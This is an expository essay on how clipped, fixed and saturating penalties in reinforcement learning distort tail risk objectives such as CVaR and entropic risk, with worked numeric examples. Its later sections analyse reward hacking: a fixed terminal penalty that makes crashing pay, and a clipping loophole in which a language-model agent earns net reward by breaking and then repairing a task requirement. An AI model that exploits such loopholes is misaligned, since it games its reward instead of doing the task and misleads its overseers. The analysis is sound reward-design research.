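# Bounded and clipped penalties for catastrophes in proxy rewards

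## Losses, proxy rewards and objectives that weigh the worst outcomes

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards for what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Designers discourage bad outcomes with penalties, which are negative rewards. A bounded penalty can never exceed a fixed value, however bad the outcome. If the limit is 10 points, a robot that wrecks a shelf and a robot that burns down the warehouse can both lose 10 points.

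Designers have practical reasons to limit penalties, and in many tasks the limits do no harm. They can cause problems when designers also want the agent to be careful about rare disasters and train it on an objective that gives the worst outcomes extra weight, because that weight applies to the limited penalties rather than to the disasters themselves.

Some vocabulary first. An agent's interaction with its environment often breaks naturally into episodes, for which Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, give plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: given what has happened so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next action. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

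return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a penalty of 10 a hundred steps ahead counts as about 3.7 now. The environment, and often the policy, involves chance, so each policy has a distribution of returns. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the mean of that distribution.

### True loss and proxy cost

The true loss of an episode, written L, is the harm it does, measured in units such as dollars or lives, with larger numbers for worse outcomes. A designer can rarely write L down in full. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on misspecified goals, gives the usual reason for this, which is that the designer's preferences are too complex to codify exactly, so the agent optimizes a proxy reward instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lists both human feedback, which may be noisy or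 inconsistent, and handwritten formulas as sources of proxy rewards. The proxy cost is the negative of the proxy reward, and training minimizes it in place of L.

The same paper defines reward hacking as any case where the proxy reward for an action far exceeds the true reward. This covers disasters with too small a penalty, as well as the pointless tricks for scoring well that the term usually brings to mind. For example, if a disaster has a true loss of 1,000 and a penalty of 10, the proxy reward is −10, the true reward is −1,000, and the gap is 990. The agent has no reason to seek out such a disaster, because it still loses points, but the penalty is far too small for the harm done.

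We can say how far a clipped penalty falls short only if L distinguishes between disasters of different severity. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that much theory measures only how far a policy falls short of the best possible one, which does not separate a disappointing policy from a disastrous one. Their own scale runs from the value of the world with no agent deployed down to the value of a world unrelated to what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves the world worse than if it had never been switched on, but this is hardly a catastrophe. L need not use this particular scale, but it has to record degrees of severity.

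### Three policies and the trouble with the mean

Suppose a designer knows L exactly and must choose among three policies.

- Policy A has a 4% chance of a loss of 10, and otherwise loses nothing.
- Policy B has a 2% chance of a loss of 1,000, and otherwise loses nothing.
- Policy C has a certain cost of 5. It might be a slow route that avoids all danger.

The mean losses are 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 for A, 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 for B, and 5 for C. A designer who minimizes the mean picks A and puts B last.

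That looks sensible, and the mean does include B's disaster, but it lets a small probability offset a large loss. If B's chance of disaster were 0.4%, its mean loss would be 4, below C's 5, and the same designer would accept a 1-in-250 chance of losing 1,000 to avoid a certain loss of 5. This is fine for an insurer with thousands of small claims, because the average is roughly what the insurer pays each year. But when a disaster happens once or not at all, the actual loss is never the average.

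Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, question the use of the mean by asking whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, also consider the mean potentially inadequate for high-stakes uses such as medical treatment, finance and transport. The alternatives below are tail-weighted objectives or close relatives of them, and each turns the distribution of losses into a single number to minimize.

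### The quantile and CVaR

The quantile, which finance calls value at risk or VaR, is the lowest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR(L) = min{ z : P(L > z) ≤ α }

The tail fraction α is the share of outcomes that count as the worst. At α = 5%, the quantile is a loss that at least 95% of episodes do not exceed. Policies A and B both have a 5% quantile of 0, because each avoids any loss at least 95% of the time. Policy C has a quantile of 5. A designer who minimizes the quantile is indifferent between A and B and prefers either to C.

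Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example. One controller costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 40%, 40% and 20%. Another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. The 30% quantiles are 2 and 1.99, so minimizing the quantile selects the second controller, despite its 20% chance of costing ten billion. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, do recommend the quantile when there is one well-defined failure state, such as a collision, and all that matters is how often the agent ends up there.

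Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, repairs the defect by averaging over the tail. It is the mean loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR(L) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to α,

where q(u) is the quantile at tail fraction u. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, which is their name for the same measure, explain the difference through two questions a bank might ask. The quantile answers "what is the minimum loss in the worst 5% of cases?" and CVaR answers "what is the expected loss in those cases?"

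A reader can check the three policies by hand by sorting 100 typical episodes of each from worst to best and averaging the losses in the first five. Policy A has four losses of 10 and one of 0, which average 40/5 = 8. Policy B has two losses of 1,000 and three of 0, which average 2,000/5 = 400. Policy C has five losses of 5, which average 5. A designer who minimizes CVaR therefore picks C rather than A, which has the lowest mean loss.

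Acerbi and Tasche's general definition of CVaR averages over exactly the worst 5% of the probability, even if that means counting only part of the probability of a given loss. This matters when catastrophes have a single fixed penalty, because they then all have the same loss. Many texts describe CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the quantile, which is correct when losses vary continuously. But A's quantile is 0 and all its outcomes are at or above 0, so this description gives the mean of 0.4.

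A second formula for CVaR comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*:

CVaR(L) = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/α }

The variable t is like a reserve set aside in advance to cover losses. CVaR is the smallest possible total of the reserve plus 1/α times the expected loss beyond it, and 1/α is 20 when α is 5%. For policy A, a reserve of 0 gives 0.4 × 20 = 8. Each unit of reserve would add 1 to the total and remove only 0.04 × 20 = 0.8, so 0 is the best reserve. It is also the best reserve for B, where it gives 20 × 20 = 400 and each unit of reserve would remove only 0.4. For C, the best reserve is 5, which leaves no excess loss and gives a total of 5.

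Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed continuous losses for simplicity and treated the general case in a later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002). Their formula suits training because t can be adjusted alongside the policy, as Chow and colleagues do.

CVaR can also be read as a precaution against wrong probabilities. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, describe it as the expected value under a worst-case change in how the environment behaves. At α = 5%, this change can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 20, as long as the total stays at 100%. A's 4% chance of losing 10 becomes 80%, and 0.8 × 10 = 8. B's 2% chance of losing 1,000 becomes 40%, and 0.4 × 1,000 = 400. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) points out that the changes are multiplicative,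 so they affect only events with nonzero probability. The precaution therefore doesn't cover a disaster that the designer's model leaves out.

Notation varies between papers. Rockafellar and Uryasev, like Chow and colleagues, state the confidence level (95%) where others state the tail fraction (5%). Papers that use rewards rather than losses measure the lower tail and maximize instead of minimizing.

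### Entropic risk and the worst case

Entropic risk weights losses exponentially instead of cutting off a tail:

entropic risk = (1/β) log E[exp(βL)]

A larger β means more aversion to risk. As β shrinks to 0, the measure approaches the mean, and as β grows without limit, it approaches the worst case. Chow and colleagues trace the exponential method to Howard and Matheson in 1972.

For small β, entropic risk is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) derives this approximation for rewards, where the risk-averse β is negative. With β = 0.01, the approximation works well for policy A, which has a variance of 3.84. It gives 0.419, and the exact figure is 0.420. It is far too low for policy B, which has a variance of 19,600. It gives 118, while the exact figure is about 609. The approximation drops the higher-order terms,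 which make up most of B's entropic risk because a loss of 1,000 makes them very large.

Choosing β is awkward because its value can reverse the designer's preference. At β = 0.01, the entropic risk is 0.42 for A and 5 for C, so the designer prefers A. At β = 1, the risk for A rises to 6.78 and the designer prefers C. The meaning of β also depends on the unit of loss. If the designer switches from dollars to cents, they must divide β by 100 to keep every choice the same. Majumdar and Pavone count this against entropic risk because a change of units should only rescale a measure of risk, as it does with CVaR.

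The worst case is the lowest level that the loss has zero probability of exceeding. It is 10 for A, 1,000 for B and 5 for C. It doesn't depend on how likely the largest loss is, so a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 1,000 counts as much as B's 2% chance. This is usually too strict for real machines. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car would never leave the garage if its goal were never to crash.

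| True value | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 | 20 | 5 |
| 5% quantile | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| CVaR at 5% | 8 | 400 | 5 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | 0.42 | about 609 | 5 |
| Worst case | 10 | 1,000 | 5 |

Each of these figures comes from applying a measure once, to the loss of a whole episode. Mortensen and Talebi study a method that applies the measure again at every step to the loss still to come, which can make an agent more cautious. Leaving discounting aside, both methods give the same figures for the three policies, because each policy involves at most one chance event.

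### Is a tail measure necessary at all?

An economist might say that objectives that give extra weight to the worst outcomes are redundant. If the loss L already reflected how much people mind each outcome, including how much they mind gambling on it, then minimizing its mean would be correct by construction. Marklund and colleagues define their true reward this way, so that the designer prefers whichever of two gambles has the higher expected return.

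Majumdar and Pavone reply that building caution into the cost can quickly turn into "cost function hacking", and that careless shaping can make a robot behave irrationally. They want costs expressed in money and the attitude to risk expressed in a separate measure. Their argument is persuasive in practice, though it does not refute the economist. A designer can defend "a fire costs 1,000 and we look at the worst 5%" more easily than a curve that combines the cost of a fire with the attitude to risk.

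Tail measures need a lot of data. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, stress how few observations come from the far tail. At α = 5%, only fifty of a thousand episodes contribute to the CVaR estimate, and under policy B only about twenty of those would contain the disaster.

People who worry about rare catastrophes mostly accept that drawback, and CVaR is especially popular with them because it responds to both the chance of a disaster and its size. On the true losses, it rates B much worse than A, and A somewhat worse than the safe policy C, as they want. But an agent in training receives the proxy cost, and a cap of 10 would leave the cost of A's disaster unchanged while cutting the cost of B's by 99%.

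## Three ways a catastrophe becomes one bounded number

That cap of 10 is an example of clipping, which replaces every loss beyond a limit c by c itself:

clipped cost = min(L, c)

Designers can also use a fixed terminal penalty. They label certain outcomes as catastrophes, end the episode when one occurs, and charge the same amount K each time:

terminal cost = K if the episode ends in a labelled catastrophe, otherwise 0

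Or they can use a saturating cost, a smooth curve that rises with the loss and levels off towards a ceiling. With a ceiling M and a width σ, one such curve is

saturating cost = M × (1 − exp(−L²/2σ²))

The table applies all three methods to losses of 5, 10, 100 and 10,000. For simplicity, c, K, M and σ all equal 10, and the designer labels any loss of 10 or more a catastrophe.

| True loss | Clipping | Fixed terminal penalty | Saturating cost |
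|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 3.93 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10.00 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 10.00 |

Below the limit, clipping preserves the order of the losses and the gaps between them, so a loss of 5 still gets half the penalty of a loss of 10. Every loss above the limit gets the same penalty as a loss exactly at the limit.

The fixed penalty depends only on whether an outcome is labeled a catastrophe, and its size, K, need not match any actual loss. With K = 50, the penalty would be five times the loss of 10 but only 1/200 of the loss of 10,000.

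Mathematically, the saturating cost keeps the order of all four losses because the curve never reaches its ceiling. But the costs of losing 100 and losing 10,000 differ by only about 2 × 10⁻²¹. A 64-bit floating-point number has about 16 significant digits, so a computer stores exactly 10 for both, and for every other loss above about 90.

All three methods therefore compress severe losses, meaning that they map losses of very different size to the same or nearly the same cost.

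### Clipping in Atari games

The best-known use of clipping comes from video games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained the same neural network design on seven Atari games, using only the screen images and the score. Because scores are much larger in some games than in others, the researchers set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. Under this rule, each of the four losses in the table would become a reward of −1.

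The rule made it easier to use one learning rate for every game. Mnih and colleagues warned that it could also hurt performance, because the agent cannot tell large rewards from small ones. Performance did not suffer much in their tests on the unmodified games, where their method beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) examines how clipping changes behaviour. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet is worth 25, but clipping makes both worth 1. An agent trained on clipped rewards learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size.

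They ran three versions of Double DQN, a successor to the 2013 program, on 57 games. One version kept the clipping, one dropped it, and one replaced it with a rescaling method called Pop-Art. Pop-Art tracks the mean and standard deviation of the returns the network is learning to predict, and uses them to put those returns on a standard scale. Each time the scale changes, it also adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions in game points stay the same, and a ghost is still worth 64 pellets.

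Simply dropping the clipping did not work well. The typical gradient size, which determines how far each update moves the network, then varied between games by more than six orders of magnitude, so no single learning rate suited them all. It varied by almost four orders of magnitude with clipping and less than two with Pop-Art.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher than the clipped agent. In Time Pilot, the clipped agent scored more in the long run, even though it shot at anything that moved and ignored the mothership. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute its lower score partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which led both agents to consider only about the next dozen seconds of play. Pop-Art also did worse than clipping on some other games,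 such as Video Pinball. Overall, it did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games, with a median improvement of 0.4%.

Restoring the true size of rewards clearly changed what the agents did, but did not reliably raise their scores. The versions without reward clipping also dropped a separate limit on prediction errors, so the comparison changed two things at once.

Clipping is still in use. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, a 2026 paper on balancing tasks, tests capping the penalty for moving fast at 4. The cap reduced the influence of rare high-speed moments on the critic, the part of the learner that predicts future returns. It also restored much of the performance in settings where training with the uncapped penalty had failed.

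### Ceilings on reward and limits on gradients

Ghosts and motherships earn points, so the Atari examples mostly show what a ceiling on reward does. A bounded penalty is a floor on reward, which the Atari rule also imposed.

A ceiling on reward makes an agent more cautious, while a floor makes it less cautious. A gamble with equal chances of gaining or losing 100 is worth 0 on average. If the designer caps only the gain at 10, the gamble appears to be worth −45, and the agent avoids it. If the designer caps only the loss at 10, the gamble appears to be worth +45, and the agent seeks it out. Capping both at 10 brings the average back to 0.

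The *Fiatlux* benchmark (2026) has a humanoid robot climb a ladder and change a light bulb. It caps the reward for progress at 5 on the ladder and 10 with the new bulb, however long the episode lasts. If the robot instead earned reward at every step for having the bulb in its socket, it would score higher by waiting until time ran out than by finishing the job. The caps remove this incentive to stall, but they don't compress the penalties for disasters.

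Gradient clipping limits how far one batch of experience can move the network's parameters, but doesn't change the rewards. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) penalize some of their agents 1,000 for every unsafe step and limit the size of the gradient to 5. This limit can weaken a rare disaster's influence on training, but an unsafe step still counts as 1,000 in the objective, which it wouldn't if they had clipped the reward.

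### Yes/no costs and fixed penalties

Safety benchmarks often record harm as a yes/no value. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated spaces where a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects. By default, the cost at each step is 1 if the robot has done something unsafe and 0 if it hasn't. Users can configure other costs, but all the ready-made benchmark environments use this one.

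In their own experiments, Ray and colleagues also merge the different hazards into a single cost. A robot receives a cost of 1 for a step in which it brushes against a vase, and the same cost if it hits a vase and a moving object at once. They keep this cost separate from the reward and require its average total per episode to stay below a limit. This suits their purpose of comparing how often different training methods lead to unsafe behaviour, but it does not measure how bad that behaviour was.

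The agents that Yun and colleagues penalize pay a fixed charge λ for every step that ends in an unsafe state. In one task, a simulated vehicle has to follow a winding path that deliberately leaves its lane, so the task reward pulls the vehicle over the line and only the penalty holds it back. The results depended heavily on λ:

- With λ = 1, only 1.8% of episodes were safe, and the worst violation was 8.12 metres beyond the lane boundary. The vehicle paid 1 for being there, exactly what it would have paid for being a centimetre over.
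- With λ = 1,000, every episode was safe, but the vehicle followed the path about half as accurately.

In a second task, a drone has to stay below a height limit. With λ = 1,000, the worst violation was 4 millimetres, and the drone received a penalty of 1,000 for it, because the penalty depends on λ and not on how far the drone exceeds the limit.

Yun and colleagues also tested two standard methods that use a yes/no cost as a constraint. In the lane task, the worst violation was 76.94 metres with one method and 1.03 metres with the other. Both methods used the same cost, so not every large violation can be blamed on it.

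None of these penalties ends the episode. A fixed terminal penalty does, so it also removes any rewards or penalties from the remaining steps. Suppose a robot has 100 steps left and receives a penalty of 1 per step for time and energy. If a crash ends the episode with a penalty of K = 10, the robot loses 10 by crashing and 100 by continuing, so crashing gives the higher return. If the robot instead earns 1 per step, the same crash lowers its return by 110, which is the penalty of 10 plus the 100 it would have earned. A designer who chooses K without considering the rest of the episode may give the robot an incentive to crash.

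### Costs that level off

The saturating curve in the table comes from robotics. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, describe PILCO, a method that learns to control a machine from very few trials. Its default cost depends only on the distance d between the machine's current state and its target:

cost = 1 − exp(−d²/2σ²)

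The penalty is roughly d²/(2σ²) close to the target, so doubling the distance d quadruples it. Farther away it levels off at 1, and the width σ determines where.

One of their tasks is to swing up a pendulum on a moving cart and balance it upright. The pendulum is half a metre long and σ is 0.25 metres. With the cart in the right place, a pendulum hanging straight down has its tip 1 metre from the target and a cost of 0.9997. A horizontal pendulum has its tip about 0.71 metres away and a cost of 0.98. The cost therefore barely changes until the pendulum rises above the horizontal.

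Deisenroth and colleagues chose this curve over the quadratic cost usual in control engineering. A quadratic cost is dominated by the worst predicted deviation from the target, which is a poor guide to improving the policy early in training, when predictions are very uncertain. The levelling off also makes an agent far from its target prefer uncertain outcomes, which the researchers count as an advantage because it encourages exploration.

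This is sensible for a pendulum, where hanging down is not a catastrophe and one failed swing is about as bad as another. The same curve would be a poor choice if d were a car's distance from its lane, because leaving the lane by 2 metres can have very different consequences from leaving it by 20.

### A bound per step, per episode or on the whole return

A statement that the penalty is at most 10 is incomplete until the designer says what the limit applies to.

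For example, two warehouse robots might each make deliveries worth 300 and do 1,000 of damage. One starts a fire that does all its damage in a single step. The other scrapes along the shelves for 100 steps and does 10 of damage at each. Ignoring discounting, their true returns are both −700. With a limit of 10, their proxy returns are as follows.

| Where the limit of 10 applies | Fire | Scraping |
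|---|---|---|
| Damage in each step | 300 − 10 = 290 | 300 − 1,000 = −700 |
| Total damage in the episode | 300 − 10 = 290 | 300 − 10 = 290 |
| The whole return | −10 | −10 |

A per-step limit hides the severity of sudden damage, but slow damage still adds up. Safety Gym's costs and Atari reward clipping both work this way. A Safety Gym robot that spends 50 steps in a dangerous area incurs a cost of 50, while a violent collision lasting one step incurs a cost of 1.

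A limit per episode hides both kinds. It also means that further damage adds no penalty once the robot reaches the limit. After the fire starts, the robot has no reason to save the rest of the building, though it can still earn rewards for deliveries.

A limit on the whole return removes even that incentive. The true return is −700, so the robot's score stays at −10 until it has made more than 690 worth of further deliveries.

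Per-step limits add up over an episode. The lane task of Yun and colleagues lasts 400 steps, so with λ = 1 the total cost can reach 400, or about 98 after discounting at 0.99. A limit of c per step allows a discounted total of up to c/(1 − γ), which is 100c when γ = 0.99. CVaR and entropic risk, as defined above, apply to the cost of a whole episode, so the larger limit is the relevant one.

### Earning a reward by breaking and repairing

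A limit per step can even turn harm into profit if the agent also earns rewards for undoing the harm.

In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train language models on multi-step tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website or solving a maths problem. They break each task into requirements, some of which depend on others, and give the model a progress score between 0 and 1. The reward for each step is the change in this score.

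Without clipping, rewards of this kind add up to the final score minus the starting score, so a model that leaves a state and comes back to it gains nothing overall. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the general result that no policy can raise its return from such rewards by going in circles. This also holds with discounting if the designer defines the rewards to account for it.

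Chen and colleagues clip most of their step rewards to between −κ and κ, with κ = 0.3, to keep them on a similar scale to the reward for completing the task. They point out that clipping breaks the property. In their example, a task has three requirements, each depending on the one before, and the model has met all three. It then breaks the first requirement, withdraws the mistake, and meets the requirement again.

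Under their formulas, each requirement is worth a third of the score. While the first is broken, it contributes nothing, and the other two count for less because they depend on it. The second keeps e⁻¹ = 0.368 of its value and the third e⁻² = 0.135, so the score falls to (0.368 + 0.135)/3 = 0.168. Withdrawing the mistake restores the second and third to full value, and meeting the first requirement again restores the rest.

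| Step | Progress score afterwards | True change | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | | |
| Break the first requirement | 0.168 | −0.832 | −0.3 |
| Withdraw the mistake | 0.667 | +0.499 | +0.3 |
| Meet the requirement again | 1 | +0.333 | +0.3 |
| Total | | 0 | +0.3 |

The model ends up where it started, but with a net reward of 0.3. The limit applies equally to gains and losses, but the model causes the damage in one step and repairs it in two, so it is penalized once and rewarded twice. If it withdrew the mistake and met the requirement in the same step, it would earn only one reward of 0.3 and break even. Much real damage follows the pattern that earns a net reward. A vase, for example, breaks in a moment but takes many steps to glue back together.

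Chen and colleagues checked 57,600 attempts from three training runs on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, and found no sign that the models learned to exploit this loophole. Between 1.2% and 1.5% of the attempts contained a break followed by a repair, and the share of rewards that came from the loophole did not trend upward during training. On average, clipping removed slightly more reward than it added. Despite the clipping, their method had a success rate of 96.9% on ALFWorld with the smaller model, compared with 86.9% for another method with the same training budget.

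On the shopping tasks, however, clipping seems to have lowered the success rate. The smaller model succeeded 63.0% of the time with κ = 0.3 and 67.7% without clipping, while the comparison method reached 65.9%. The clip cut off the large changes in score that occur when the model opens or abandons a product. The test was small and compared settings on the same 256 tasks used to report the results, so the exact gap deserves little weight. Chen and colleagues also wrote a version that carries the clipped-off part of each change over to later steps, so that the rewards add up correctly if the episode lasts long enough, but did not use it in any reported run.

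## What tail measures compute from a bounded penalty

Suppose a designer clips the loss of each whole episode at c = 10 and trains the agent to minimize a tail measure of the clipped loss. Policy A (a 4% chance of losing 10) and policy C (a certain loss of 5) keep their true losses, but policy B's 2% chance of losing 1,000 becomes a 2% chance of losing 10.

### Quantiles and CVaR after clipping

For any level z below c, the clipped loss exceeds z exactly when the true loss does, and the clipped loss never exceeds c. Clipping therefore leaves a quantile unchanged if it is at or below c, and otherwise lowers it to c:

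VaR(min(L, c)) = min(VaR(L), c)

The same formula appears in insurance. *Optimal Retention for a Stop-Loss Reinsurance* (Cai and Tan, 2007) studies contracts under which an insurer pays losses up to a limit c and a second company, the reinsurer, pays the rest. The insurer's loss is then min(L, c), and the paper derives its quantile in this form.

We derive the CVaR of the clipped loss from the definition of CVaR as an average of quantiles. At each tail fraction u, the clipped quantile is the smaller of q(u) and c, so the CVaR is the average of these values over the worst fraction α.

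If c is below the quantile q(α), every quantile in the tail is above c. Clipping sets them all to c, so CVaR equals c.

If c is at or above q(α), only losses in the tail can exceed c, and clipping removes the part of each that lies above it. Those parts add up to the excess beyond the bound, E[max(L − c, 0)], and averaging over the tail divides this by α:

CVaR(min(L, c)) = CVaR(L) − E[max(L − c, 0)]/α

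When losses above zero vary continuously, this is equivalent to Cai and Tan's formula for what the insurer has left to pay. The derivation from quantiles also covers policies like B, which have only two possible losses.

For B, the expected excess over the bound is 0.02 × 990 = 19.8, so the mean falls from 20 to 0.2. CVaR at 5% falls by 20 times as much (396), from 400 to 4.

In Cai and Tan's model, a reinsurer covers the part of the loss above c and charges a premium of E[max(L − c, 0)] plus a margin, which the insurer counts as a cost. A clipped reward includes no such premium, so the loss above c drops out of the agent's objective and falls on whoever suffers the disaster.

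How much clipping removes depends on how heavy the tail is. Cai and Tan use an exponential and a Pareto distribution as examples, each with a mean loss of 1,000. Under the Pareto distribution, the probability of losing more than x is (2,000/(x + 2,000))³, so very large losses are more likely than under the exponential. Their 10% quantiles are almost the same, at 2,303 for the exponential and 2,309 for the Pareto. The table shows our calculations for a limit of 5,000.

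| | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, true | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mean, clipped | 993 | 918 |
| CVaR at 10%, true | 3,303 | 4,463 |
| CVaR at 10%, clipped | 3,235 | 3,647 |
| CVaR at 1%, true | 5,605 | 11,925 |
| CVaR at 1%, clipped | 4,931 | 5,000 |

For the Pareto losses, clipping removes 8% of the mean, 18% of CVaR at 10% and 58% of CVaR at 1%. At 1%, the true quantile of 7,283 is above the limit, so the clipped CVaR equals the limit. A designer might lower α from 10% to 1% to be more careful about extreme losses. This makes the gap between the two distributions more than five times as wide with true losses, but shrinks it from 412 to 69 with clipped losses.

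### A single fixed penalty

Now suppose that every catastrophe costs K, that it happens with probability p, and that there are no other costs. The reserve formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev gives CVaR directly. With a reserve t between 0 and K, the total to minimize is

t + p(K − t)/α

Each unit of reserve adds 1 to the total and removes p/α. If p is smaller than α, the best reserve is 0 and the total is K × p/α. If p is larger than α, the best reserve is K, and so is the total. Together:

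CVaR = K × min(1, p/α)

*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) derives the equivalent result for rewards. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula for K = 1, where a classifier's mistake counts as the catastrophe.

As long as the probability of catastrophe, p, stays below α, CVaR is p times a constant. At α = 5%, CVaR with a penalty of 10 equals the mean with a penalty of 200, so a 2% chance of catastrophe scores 4 and a 4% chance scores 8.

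Once the probability of catastrophe exceeds α, the score stops rising. A 6% chance and a 90% chance both score 10, although their mean penalties still differ, at 0.6 and 9.

If all catastrophes were equally bad, the two policies should have the same CVaR, because both end in catastrophe throughout their worst 5% of episodes. But suppose that nine in ten catastrophes cause a loss of 1,000 and the tenth causes a loss of 10,000. The policy with a 90% chance of catastrophe then has a 9% chance of a 10,000 loss. Such losses fill its worst 5% of episodes, so its true CVaR is 10,000. The policy with a 6% chance of catastrophe has only a 0.6% chance of a 10,000 loss. Losses of 1,000 make up the remaining 4.4% of its tail, so its true CVaR is (60 + 44)/0.05 = 2,080. Once catastrophes are more common than α, CVaR can differ between policies like these only because of differences in severity, which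 a fixed penalty removes.

A small difference in other losses can easily turn the tie into a bad choice. If safety inspections add 0.1 to the loss per episode under the policy with the 6% chance, its bounded CVaR is 10.1. A designer who minimizes CVaR would then choose the policy with the 90% chance of catastrophe.

### Other measures of a two-valued cost

Zhai and colleagues concluded from the formula that training on CVaR can't improve on the ordinary classifier with the fewest mistakes on average, because that classifier also has the lowest CVaR of mistakes. Holland (2024) calls this "criterion collapse" in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* and extends the result to quantiles, entropic risk and several other measures. The same argument implies that a policy with the lowest probability of catastrophe is optimal under all of these measures for an agent whose only loss is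 a fixed penalty. Some of these measures also allow ties. Holland points out that all available options have the same CVaR if each fails more often than α.

Reshaping the penalty before averaging it doesn't help either, because any function turns two possible costs into at most two new ones.

Measures that don't always rise with the cost can avoid the collapse, but may give worse results. The variance of a fixed penalty is K²p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. A designer who minimized it would prefer a 99% chance of catastrophe to a 50% chance. Holland finds the same kind of reversal for a generalization of the variance.

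Zhai and colleagues found a better way around this for classifiers, which is to choose among several at random. In their example, five classifiers each label 90% of the examples correctly, and at least four of the five are right on any given example. A single classifier gets 10% of the examples wrong, so its CVaR at 10% is 1. If the user picks one of the five at random for each prediction, the chance of a mistake on any one example is at most 20%, so CVaR falls to 0.2 while average accuracy stays at 90%.

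This works because they average over the random pick before looking for the worst examples. It does not carry over to an agent when the tail consists of whole episodes, because an episode that ends in catastrophe receives the full penalty K even if a random draw selected the policy.

### Entropic risk and the worst case

Entropic risk also has a simple formula when the only cost is a penalty K with probability p. Latha and colleagues derive it in reward form:

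entropic risk = (1/β) log(1 − p + p × exp(βK))

The true loss uses the size of the disaster, D, in place of K. With β = 0.01, policy B's entropic risk is about 609 under the true loss and 0.21 under the bounded penalty.

The collapse is so large because entropic risk weights each episode by exp(β × cost). An episode with a cost of 1,000 gets about 22,000 times the weight of an episode with no cost. At a cost of 10, it gets only 1.1 times the weight, so the bounded entropic risk is close to the bounded mean of 0.2.

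The effect can also be described as a change in the designer's attitude to risk. Latha and colleagues prove that dividing every reward by 100 has the same effect as dividing the risk parameter by 100 and then dividing the result by 100. The bound divides B's disaster by 100, from 1,000 to 10. At β = 0.0001, B's true entropic risk is 21, and a hundredth of that is the bounded figure of 0.21. The bound therefore makes the designer a hundred times less averse to the risk of B's disaster, while their aversion to A's stays the same.

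When the loss is clipped at c, its worst case is the smaller of c and the true worst case. With a fixed penalty K for catastrophe and no other losses, the worst case is K for every policy that has any chance of catastrophe.

Without the bound, the objectives differ in how strongly they respond to severity. If B's true disaster grows from 1,000 to 1,001, the mean rises by 0.02, CVaR by 0.4, entropic risk by almost 1, and the worst case by exactly 1. With the bound, none of them changes. The measures that respond most strongly to severity therefore lose the most information when the penalty is bounded.

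### Infinite entropic risk

For some losses, though, entropic risk doesn't work at all without a bound. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, model the part of a loss above a high threshold with a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive, the probability falls like a power of x, as in Cai and Tan's Pareto losses, where ξ = 1/3. For such losses, CVaR is finite if ξ is below 1, but entropic risk is infinite for every positive β.

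We derive this from a lower bound on the average of exp(βL), which entropic risk depends on. For any level x, losses greater than x contribute at least exp(βx) × P(L > x) to that average. As x increases, the exponential grows faster than the power law shrinks, so the product grows without limit and the average is infinite.

In the Pareto example with β = 0.001, the product rises from about 100 at x = 10,000 to about 360,000 at x = 20,000. Even the exponential losses have infinite entropic risk when β is 0.001 or more, though it is finite for smaller β.

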